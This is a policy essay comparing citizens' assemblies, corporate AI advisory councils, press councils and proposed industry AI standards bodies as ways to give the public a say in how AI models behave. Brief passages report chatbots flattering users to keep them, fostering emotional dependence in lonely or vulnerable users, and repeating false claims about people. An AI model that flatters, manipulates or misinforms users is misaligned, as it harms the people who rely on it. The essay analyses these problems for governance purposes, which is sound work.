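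The same sessions gave officials a chance to talk members out of unwelcome ideas. Neither Chwalisz nor Belon reports how many recommendations were dropped because they overlapped with others and how many because officials objected. The unanimous vote suggests members could accept the result, but by then they had worked for months and may have preferred a weaker bill to none. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the assembly's reputation, so an account from a member who lost an argument in those sessions would be a useful check.

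The city could not carry out some of the bill's measures alone. It could extend support for young people leaving the care system from age 18 to 25, because that is a city responsibility. But the 3,000 additional places in emergency housing depended on the national government, which the city could only lobby. The city promised to review progress after a year, in July 2025. Belon's interview and Chwalisz's essay appeared before then, so they are evidence that the council adopted the members' text, but not that fewer people slept on the street because of it.

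### Parisians' decision powers and the 2026 election

The third group worked on democracy. The members addressed the city council in their own name in a draft resolution, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* ("New decision-making powers for Parisians", 2025). Mehr Demokratie reports that they had heard 44 experts and institutional representatives over 15 half-day sessions. The council adopted the resolution, which contained 20 measures, in 2025.

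The 18th measure proposed citizens' assemblies for the arrondissements, the districts of Paris (Ville de Paris, 2025). Members, district politicians and officials then worked out a common framework, and the council allowed any district that wanted an assembly to set one up. A permanent body thus helped to spread its own model. But a single consultation can have a similar effect, as the idea for the Paris assembly itself came from a 2019 consultation that drew more than 9,000 contributions.

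Municipal elections in March 2026 then tested the assembly's permanence. The new council elected Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor with 103 votes from its 163 members, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire had been first deputy to the previous mayor, Anne Hidalgo, so the mayoralty did not pass to an opponent of her policies.

Grégoire took office during a scandal over sexual abuse in after-school care. In May he convened a citizens' convention on child protection and the school week, separate from the permanent assembly. Boursorama's *Crise du périscolaire à Paris* (2026) reports that a lottery picked 80 parents from more than 1,500 volunteers. After a month of hearings and visits, 77 percent of the votes favored a four-day school week. Grégoire preferred four and a half days. Boursorama's *Périscolaire à Paris* reports that he told the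 parents their recommendations were not his convictions, but that he would work on all their scenarios.

Asking parents made sense because they knew the schools and had children at risk. But the choice also shows that a host with a permanent assembly can still convene a different group to get the public's advice on a particular question.

The council scheduled a debate on the parents' report for July 15, 2026. It was due to adopt its rules of procedure for the new term the same day, according to Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de juillet 2026* (2026). Those rules have given the assembly its formal standing since 2021, and the published agenda does not indicate whether the new version will continue to do so. It is also unclear whether the city will select a fourth group by lot. Ostbelgien's decree gives its assemblies more security, because parliament would have to change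 the law to stop them.

### What permanence added

A 2025 French convention gives some idea of what can happen without a permanent body. The government asked 133 adults and 20 young people, all but the youngest drawn by lottery, to spend six months examining how schools organize children's time.

The members reported in November 2025. Nearly a year later, as pupils blockaded their schools over similar demands, members complained that the government had done nothing with their proposals. Boursorama's *La mobilisation des lycées, un "écho" à des propositions citoyennes* reports that the education minister had met them once and put off any debate on school hours until the presidential election. Former members had founded an association to keep campaigning for the proposals.

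This is the members' account, but it shows how Ostbelgien's Council is useful. In Ostbelgien, parliament would have had to debate the recommendations twice within the year. The Council would have had staff and a recognized right to ask what was happening, so the members would not have needed an association of their own.

But Grégoire's convention was also a one-off, and the city council scheduled a debate on its report within weeks. A host government that wants an assembly's advice will respond promptly even if the assembly is temporary. A permanent body matters more when the government loses interest or finds the recommendations inconvenient.

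Control over the agenda also depends on the design. Ostbelgien's Council can raise a subject that no politician has asked about, but parliament now reserves a place for topics of its own. In Paris, the group with the strongest instrument, the bill, had to choose from the mayor's list, which a one-off assembly could also have done.

Permanent bodies have also learned from experience. Paris shortened its terms and widened its lottery, Ostbelgien improved how assemblies justify their recommendations, and a later group there could reopen the issue of phones in schools. But much of this knowledge stays with the staff. In Paris, all the members leave together, so the secretariat soon knows far more about running an assembly than any member does.

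A single assembly could probably have achieved much of the rest. It can hear witnesses, reach a considered view and give its members more confidence in public life. It could even write a bill with officials, provided the host agreed beforehand. Neither Velghe and colleagues nor Chwalisz compares these places with similar ones that held only single assemblies, so how much of the credit belongs to permanence is a matter of judgment.

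*Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, compares eight bodies in Belgium, France, Germany, Austria and the European Union. Most were purely consultative, and their influence depended heavily on political commitment and oversight. El Herfi, Kies and Paulis consider Ostbelgien's model the most firmly built into law and politics, and cite it as a case where good design produced tangible effects on policy.

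The design may not be the only reason for this. A parliament that binds itself by decree to hold assemblies and debate their results was probably more willing to listen in the first place. If so, a reluctant parliament that copied the decree would benefit less from it.

El Herfi and colleagues recommend that Luxembourg give any permanent body a legal basis that survives changes of government. They also want institutions to give reasoned replies, citizens' committees to follow up on those replies, and the body to be independent of both parliament and government. Even Ostbelgien falls somewhat short of that independence, because the secretary who chooses the experts and manages the budget works for the parliament.

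### What does not carry over to AI

El Herfi and colleagues found no citizens' council model that Luxembourg could simply copy, although Luxembourg is a small European democracy that borders Ostbelgien. An AI company differs from Ostbelgien much more than Luxembourg does.

Ostbelgien and Paris are public authorities, each with one territory and one electorate. Their politicians can ignore an assembly, but they have to face voters afterwards. Opposition parties can also take up proposals that the government rejects. In Paris they were invited to every plenary session, and some French parties used the school convention's ideas in their election campaigns. An AI developer has no opposition party that could replace its management. It could also promise its council two debates a year and later drop the promise without changing any law.

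The lottery would also be harder to organize. Paris could start from its electoral rolls and add the residents missing from them, but there is no comparable list of the people an AI model affects.

An AI developer would have less excuse than Paris for not acting on a council's proposals, because it can change its own model specification, training and filters, whereas the city needed the national government to open more emergency housing. Checking the result would be harder, though. Parents in Ostbelgien can easily find out whether their children's school has banned phones. Members of a council on AI behavior could read a new rule in the specification, but they would have to test the model repeatedly to find out whether it followed the rule.

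## What became of technology companies' advisory councils?

Technology companies have also set up standing bodies to advise them, though with less protection than Ostbelgien's decree provides. Google closed one after nine days, Twitter closed another after a change of owner, and most members of Axon's board resigned in protest. OpenAI's council on well-being opposed a product that the company later shelved. Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the five whose decisions can bind its company, and only on individual posts and accounts.

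The experience of these bodies is good evidence of how companies treat outside advisers. It is weak evidence of how well ordinary people would do in the same role, because the members were experts and civic organizations rather than people drawn by lottery.

### Google's nine-day council

Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to consider some of Google's hardest questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google picked eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish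 a summary of their discussions. Walker did not mention any right for the council to get information from Google, or any obligation for Google to respond to its advice.

One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on March 30. Two days later, thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove James because of her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Google ended the council on April 4, explaining that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

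The dispute was about who belonged on the council, which had not yet given any advice that Google might have wanted to escape. Because Google had chosen every member, it had to defend each choice. A lottery would also have seated controversial members, since any representative sample of Americans includes people whose opinions many Google employees reject, but nobody could have accused Google of selecting them for those opinions.

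### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter's council lasted much longer. The company formed it in 2016 from organizations that work on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide, and it had about 100 members by the end. The members were volunteers who advised Twitter's staff when asked, but they had no authority over policy and did not review disputes about particular posts, as WHYY's *Musk’s Twitter disbands its Trust and Safety advisory group* reports.

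By 2019, some members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council thought the company had stopped listening to them. In a letter to its leadership, they complained that they got no advance notice of policy or product changes and learned of them too late to answer journalists' questions. Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening* (2019) reports that some said Twitter had left their messages unanswered for months. The members asked to meet the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to discuss what the council was for. The council lasted three more years despite these complaints, so its survival doesn't show that Twitter valued its advice.

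After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he said he would form a new council to help make major content decisions, then changed his mind. On December 8, three members of the existing council resigned and publicly disputed his claims about users' safety. Musk amplified accusations that Twitter's advisers and former managers had done too little about child exploitation, and the three became targets of online attacks. On December 12, Twitter dissolved the council by email less than an hour before it was due to meet. CPJ (2022), a press freedom group that belonged to the council, reported that Twitter offered "bilateral or small group meetings" instead.

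In CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), sixteen former members wrote that Twitter had not consulted the full council since the takeover, although senior staff had assured them that the work would continue. Those assurances did not hold once the new owner disagreed, and the council was disbanded. The takeover also stalled Ovadya's pilot of a platform assembly.

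Attacks on members would be a more serious problem for a citizens' assembly, because somebody picked by lottery may not have the employer and colleagues who can help a charity's representative deal with threats. A company that invites members of the public to discuss its most divisive rules would need to protect their privacy and safety, including after they leave.

### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, made its advisers more specific promises. Under the operating principles in the Axon AI Ethics Board's first report, the company would discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, explain the logic of its algorithms, describe their training data and list their inputs. Each year, one board member served as an ombudsperson to whom Axon's AI staff could take concerns. Axon also promised to publish one or two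 reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*.

The board used this access to study face recognition. Its members asked Axon detailed technical questions and worked through three possible uses, such as identifying a driver who had forgotten her license. In 2019, they concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify on body cameras, and that it worked less well on women, young people and people of color. Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products given the state of the technology, as Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* records. (The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, staffed the board.)

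Civil rights groups doubted the arrangement from the start. In an April 2018 open letter, more than 40 organizations told the board that it would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to people from heavily policed communities. The members later conceded that they did not represent every community in which police might use face recognition, and called for legislation because companies could not entirely regulate themselves.

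In 2022, after more than a year of studying Taser-armed drones, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot in which police would have used a drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. On June 2, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to install the drones in schools and other public places. The board had never considered that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as the operating principles required.

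Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they could only advise and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that this time Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon halted the plan at about the same time, so the public outcry and the resignations appear to have achieved more than the vote.

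When nine respected experts resign together, newspapers report it and customers may ask questions. Lay members selected by lottery would have less of this leverage, because the company could replace them by drawing more names.

Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone. By then, Axon had bought a drone manufacturer and was still exploring armed drones.

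Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, the company and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Sentinel Colorado reports that Smith told the press the technology had become much more accurate, and that Friedman wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind that claim. The board based its 2019 advice on how reliable the technology was then, so the new trial does not necessarily contradict it. But the board had intended to revisit the subject as the technology improved, and it could not examine Smith's evidence because it no longer existed by 2025.

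### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's council deals with model behavior more directly. The company introduced it on October 14, 2025, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), and said its subjects would include how AI should behave in complex or sensitive situations. The six members named there specialize in health, child development and the psychological effects of technology. Some had already advised OpenAI informally on which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI kept the final say, writing "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

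Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would get a mode for erotic conversations. In January 2026, the council unanimously opposed it. Members argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", because some users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays this account from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the public learned of the vote from the press rather than from OpenAI.

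OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved the mode indefinitely later that month. It is hard to judge how much the council contributed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), employees and investors had objected too. The company's age detection had also at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The council's objection may have helped employees make their case, or OpenAI may have reached the same decision without it.

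The relationship continued after the vote, at least at first. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27, 2026), OpenAI described working closely with the council's experts on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also working with an independent advisory group on mathematics, after one of its models had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group's task, set out in OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, is to guide how such results are reviewed and communicated. Separate groups bring the right expertise to each subject, but they also let the company decide which group to bring a question to, and a dispute over a chatbot's political opinions would fall to neither of these two groups.

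### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, issued its first rulings in January 2021. Meta pays for it through a trust, whose trustees can remove members for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for how they decide a case.

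A case usually begins when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one that somebody has reported. The user appeals to Meta first. If Meta stands by its decision, the user can appeal to the Oversight Board, which chooses which appeals to hear and takes only a tiny fraction of them. Meta can also refer cases to the board. A panel of five members questions Meta, considers public comments and drafts a ruling, which a majority of the whole board must approve. Meta then has to restore or remove the post unless doing so could break the law.

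The board can add recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but can reject them. Meta also reports on how far it has carried them out, so it is an important source on its own compliance, much as Paris officials assess their own progress.

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier version of the Democracy Levels to rate the board's two powers. It puts the delegation of content decisions at Level 4, though within a very small remit, and the policy recommendations at Level 1. It rates both below Level 1 for representation, which fits the membership, since the board's members were not chosen to mirror Meta's users.

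Meta had practical reasons to divide the powers this way. Restoring one post takes almost no work, whereas a new policy may require different software, more moderators and changes for billions of users. Five people who have studied a single post also know fairly little about how a general rule would work in dozens of languages. Still, Meta gave up the decisions that were easiest for it to hand over.

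After Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, it referred the decision to its Oversight Board. In May, the board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and gave Facebook six months to reconsider. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. The board's access to information was limited. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions about the case, and later in 2021 the board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a program that gave prominent users' posts extra review.

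Meta bypassed the board on a much larger question in January 2025, when it announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. It had asked the board for advisory opinions on some earlier policies, but not on these changes. In April, more than three months after the new rules took effect, the board criticized Meta for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure, and called on it to assess the effects on human rights. Meta had not broken any ruling, because the board's binding power did not extend to Meta's rules.

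The board has applied its procedure to generative AI, but mainly to AI-generated content that people post. In June 2025, for example, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a manipulated video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to promote an online game.

The Oversight Board's procedure would suit a chatbot's answers badly. A ruling can remove or restore a post because the post stays in one place, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, usually for one person, so deleting a bad answer does nothing to prevent the next one. To change the model's behavior, a board would have to order changes to the model specification, training or filters. Meta kept general decisions of this kind for itself, so an AI company that copied the Oversight Board exactly would give its board very little binding power over the model's behavior.

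### Does costly advice end a council?

Critics often suspect that company councils last only until they conflict with the company's interests. Axon's drone plan fits that suspicion fairly well. Smith wanted to develop a product, the board opposed it, and he bypassed the board.

The other cases fit less well. Google's council had caused the company no trouble except a controversy over its members. Twitter closed its council after the company was sold, and no particular recommendation seems to have prompted the decision. Axon's own board had asked for a real sacrifice in 2019, when it advised against face recognition, and it continued for three more years. The sacrifice was smaller, though, if the technology was not yet good enough to sell. OpenAI kept consulting its council after the council voted unanimously against a product that Altman had suggested would increase revenue. Facebook accepted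 the Oversight Board's ruling on Trump, and the board continued to operate.

Companies may seldom need to close a council that annoys them, because ignoring it is easier and attracts less attention. Twitter left its council's messages unanswered, OpenAI told its advisers that it would proceed anyway, and Meta changed its rules without asking. A council's lifespan is therefore a poor measure of its influence. These five well-known cases may also underrepresent councils that quietly persuade a company to drop a bad idea, because those successes rarely make the news.

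### Who controls the councils

What council members could do when a company lost interest depended more on four features of the councils' design than on the price of their advice.

| Body | Who can dissolve it | Who sets the agenda | What information it can demand | Whether its advice is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Google, under its AI principles | No stated right | Google planned a summary |
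| Twitter's council | Twitter | Mostly Twitter's staff | No stated right | Members sometimes spoke out themselves |
| Axon's board | Axon | Axon's product plans and the board's own concerns | Details of algorithms, training data and inputs, by company promise | Yes, in reports |
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI | No stated right | No regular reports promised |
| Oversight Board | The trust gives it some protection, but it needs Meta's money and cooperation | The board chooses among appeals; Meta can refer cases and request policy opinions | It can question Meta, which may decline to answer | Yes, with public replies from Meta |

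Publishing the advice seems to have helped most. Friedman could hold Axon to its advisory board's conclusions about face recognition six years later because the board had published its reasons, and regulators and journalists can consult the Oversight Board's criticism of the 2025 changes. When advice stays private, outsiders depend on leaks to find out whether a company followed it.

Control of the agenda also matters, but it is of limited use without information. The Oversight Board can choose its own cases and still not learn about a program such as cross-check. The problem is harder for advisers on AI, because only the company can inspect much of what shapes a model's behavior.

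Outside technical organizations have started to get that kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, whose task is to independently evaluate how well its models are aligned, safeguarded and monitored. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes and rules on publication. The assessors are not a public council and have no mandate to decide how a model should behave. But a council with a right to see their findings could check, without relying on the company's word, whether a promised change had reached the model.

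## Could AI developers share one body, as newspapers share a press council?

A council inside one company can influence only that company, which will find it hard to take advice that drives users to competitors. Suppose OpenAI's advisers persuaded it to make ChatGPT less flattering. Many people enjoy flattery, and some would switch to a competitor's more flattering chatbot. If all the large developers adopted the rule together, none of them would lose those users to another. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly want common safety standards so that caution doesn't put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

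A shared body would leave users with less choice, though. Someone who finds one chatbot preachy can now switch to another, but switching would not help if every developer followed the same rule. It would therefore matter even more who writes the rule.

Newspapers have long had a similar problem. An intrusive story sells copies, and an editor who turns it down may lose readers to a rival who prints it. In many countries, newspapers have responded by setting up a press council, which judges complaints under a code of conduct its members have accepted.

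### From complaint to correction

Suppose a British newspaper wrongly reports that a teacher lost her job for stealing. If the paper belongs to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the country's largest press regulator, her complaint goes through four steps:

1. She complains, normally within four months of publication, and identifies the part of the Editors' Code of Practice that she thinks the paper broke. Here it would be the clause on accuracy.
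2. The newspaper has up to 28 days to settle the matter with her, for example by offering a correction.
3. If they can't agree, IPSO's staff collect evidence from both sides and its Complaints Committee decides whether the paper broke the code.
4. If the committee upholds the complaint, it can order the paper to print a correction or the ruling itself, and can determine where it appears.

Most of the committee's members are lay members, meaning people who don't work in the press. They apply for the job and a panel appoints them, so they are not a cross-section of the country. A different committee, made up mostly of editors, writes the code, so outsiders have a majority only when IPSO applies it. A public body for AI behavior would mainly want a say in writing the rules.

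### Britain's publishers and the councils they left

Britain has replaced its press council several times. The first began work in 1953, after a royal commission recommended it. It had no lay members until the 1960s, when it became the Press Council. By the end of the 1980s it had lost the confidence of politicians and editors, and the Press Complaints Commission replaced it in 1991.

The Commission had a lay majority but little power to investigate. In 2009, after *The Guardian* reported that phone hacking at the *News of the World* went far beyond one reporter, the Commission investigated and found no evidence that the tabloid had materially misled it. The Commission withdrew its own report in 2011, when the scandal closed the tabloid. Northern & Shell, which published the *Daily Express*, had left the Commission earlier that year, and the Commission could not make it return.

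Lord Justice Leveson, who led a public inquiry into the scandal, reported in November 2012. He recommended a new self-regulatory body, independent of editors and government, with incentives for publishers to join and a legal procedure for certifying its independence. As the main incentive, Parliament passed a provision under which a publisher that had not joined a recognized regulator could have to pay both sides' legal costs in a lawsuit, even if it won. No government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

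Most national newspapers joined IPSO, which opened in 2014. It has never applied for recognition, because many publishers considered the official scheme a step towards political control. The *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* stayed out and handle complaints themselves. A second regulator, Impress, won recognition in 2016, but its members are mostly small and local publishers. IPSO can fine a member up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings, but it fined nobody in its first ten years.

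Publishers have less choice in Denmark. The Media Liability Act of 1991 set up a Press Council that automatically covers printed newspapers and the main broadcasters, and also covers online outlets that register. No Danish newspaper can withdraw as Northern & Shell did. The Council can order an outlet to publish a ruling, and an editor who refuses commits an offence. But only two of its eight members represent the public, alongside two lawyers, two journalists and two people from editorial management. Denmark therefore has fuller participation from publishers than Britain, but lay people hold a smaller share of the seats.

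### Brokers and advertisers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory body, oversees American brokerage firms. It can put a firm out of business by expelling it, because firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong. FINRA drafts its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026).

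Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) gets near-universal compliance without advertisers signing up, because newspapers, broadcasters and poster companies agree not to run advertisements that break the code. Anyone can complain, including people the advertisement has not harmed, and one complaint can be enough to start an investigation.

| Body | Who has to take part | Who writes the rules | Strongest sanction | Seats for outsiders |
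|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPSO | Publishers that choose to join | A committee consisting mostly of editors | A fine of up to £1 million | A majority on the Complaints Committee |
| Danish Press Council | Printed newspapers and main broadcasters, by law | The law requires sound press ethics; the press drafts guidance | An order to publish, with criminal penalties for refusal | Two of eight for the public, plus two lawyers |
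| ASA | In practice, every advertiser | A committee of industry bodies | Media refuse the advertisement; regulators can take over the case | About two-thirds of its council |
| FINRA | Firms that sell securities to the public | FINRA, with federal approval | Expulsion from the business | A majority on its board |

The "public" governors on FINRA's board are public only in the sense that they are independent of the brokerage industry. Many have had careers in finance, law or government. None of the four bodies chooses members by lottery.

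### What AI developers share so far

No industry body yet takes complaints about AI models from the public and rules on them for several developers. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares safety research and information about threats among its members. It belongs to the companies and has no public representatives. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, includes charities and universities as well as technology companies, both as members and on its board. It doesn't include ordinary members of the public, and its guidance is not binding. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it had not seen the Partnership change how the companies behaved.

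The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the industry. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and sets up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

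These layers cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether a model behaves as its developer intended, but not what the developer ought to intend. The Accord also names no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass different tests. The signatories promise to meet to set standards, but the public has no seat at those meetings. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations before it reports on AI's risks and opportunities. These groups would be consulted, but senior officials run the Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

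The embedded-evaluator pledges offer deeper access but cover fewer companies. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted by Le360. Altman agreed within hours, and OpenAI named its first four evaluator organizations in November. These evaluators could solve the problem that ruined the Press Complaints Commission, which had to rely on what a newspaper chose to tell it, but the pledges don't provide for public representation.

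Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a shared body, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had just proposed something similar. His version would have industry funding and a board that includes independent experts and representatives from developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The most advanced companies would have to submit new models for review before selling them. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown. Le360's account of his design mentions no lay members.

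OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the three companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The authority would then follow FINRA's model but lack the government oversight that gives FINRA its power. Brokers can't ignore FINRA, but an AI developer could decline to join the new authority and keep selling its models.

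Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a small group of AI companies shouldn't define the rules for everyone. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but says they can't replace public oversight.

Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. A joint rule against flattery could attract a similar claim, since the companies would be agreeing to make their products less appealing. Le360 reports that a shared body would need a law partly for this reason. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley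 and Rao reject the industry's request for an antitrust exemption and call it a ruse.

Since October, the companies have moved towards asking for mandatory rules. At the end of November, Amodei proposed that Congress consider mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In saying so, he came close to conceding that a voluntary body can't solve the problem it was meant to solve. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small ones could not. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

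Six governments and ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which backs common technical standards and some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but both signed the White House Accord. Developers can thus choose among agreements, much as British publishers choose among regulators. The Paris call gives the public no seat alongside the governments and companies.

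### California's auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on September 9, 2026, but neither law requires anyone to take part. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Customers can use a registry to find auditors who meet the standards, but it gives the public no role in deciding how a model should behave.

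SB 813 covers a more select group of auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. A developer may pay an organization market rates to assess its model, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire such an organization or undergo an audit to operate in California.

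Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to take part. In the first design, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models, and their plans would have had to cover risks including "malign persuasion", a matter of model behavior. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how legislators replaced this design and later dropped a planned state commission. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. Britain's costs provision was also dropped, and IPSO's experience suggests that large companies can do without official recognition when it brings them so little.

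The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and it must consult consumer, labor and civil society organizations "as appropriate". The law doesn't require the agency to include members of the public, but the agency can add any other stakeholders it considers relevant. It could therefore, without a new law, invite a panel chosen by lot to help identify the standards. The agency would pass the panel's views to the legislature in its report on the working groups, though developers could still ignore them.

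### Stanford's industry-wide forum

Several developers have come closest to consulting the public together through the Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs. According to the Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the first members were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that had also worked on Anthropic's public constitution. The Lab announced two more members, DoorDash and Microsoft, before the forum started in the autumn of 2025. PayPal and DoorDash are better known for using AI than for building it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies planning the standards body, were not among the six members.

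The forum asks what people want from AI agents and how companies should develop them responsibly. It uses the Lab's established deliberation method, which in Meta's Community Forums included briefing materials, small-group discussions and questions to experts. Two of the Meta forums, on chatbots and agents, involved 1,500 people from six countries. Siu reports that participants were open to a range of uses as long as the companies kept them properly informed. This finding is useful, but a company could meet that condition with a clearer on-screen notice and leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

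What the companies hoped to gain from the industry-wide forum is much better documented than what they did with its results. Siu expected it to show them what users want, build trust and help develop industry standards in the long term. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab later announced a larger forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Repeating the forum is a step towards permanence, but the companies describe its output as feedback and have no deadline to respond to it, whereas Meta must answer its Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days. Siu says that voluntary experiments aren't enough.

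One advantage of a shared forum over six separate ones is that all six companies would hear from the same sample of people. If participants said that an agent should ask before spending a user's money, no company could easily claim that its own customers were different. The companies could also adopt the rule at the same time, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage for each. Before the forum met, they would need to promise to respond to its recommendations and to publish their responses side by side.

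### What AI lacks

A press council can work with a short code because editors broadly agree on the basics. They may argue about whether a story was accurate, but none defends inaccuracy. AI developers have comparable agreement about extreme cases, such as refusing to help build a biological weapon, but not about how warm an AI companion should be or how readily a model should discuss suicide. A shared body would be most useful on these questions, because a developer that adopts a strict answer may lose users. It would therefore first have to write a code, and a council whose members come mainly from the industry has no special claim to decide how warm is too warm.

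The complaints procedure also depends on a published article and a person who can object to it. If a chatbot tells a stranger that the teacher is a thief, she may never find out, and the stranger has no reason to complain because he believes it. Even if he sends her the conversation, the developer can't get a correction to everyone who got the same answer. Complaints are even harder to rely on when a model slowly makes a lonely user dependent on it, because that user may be the least likely to object.

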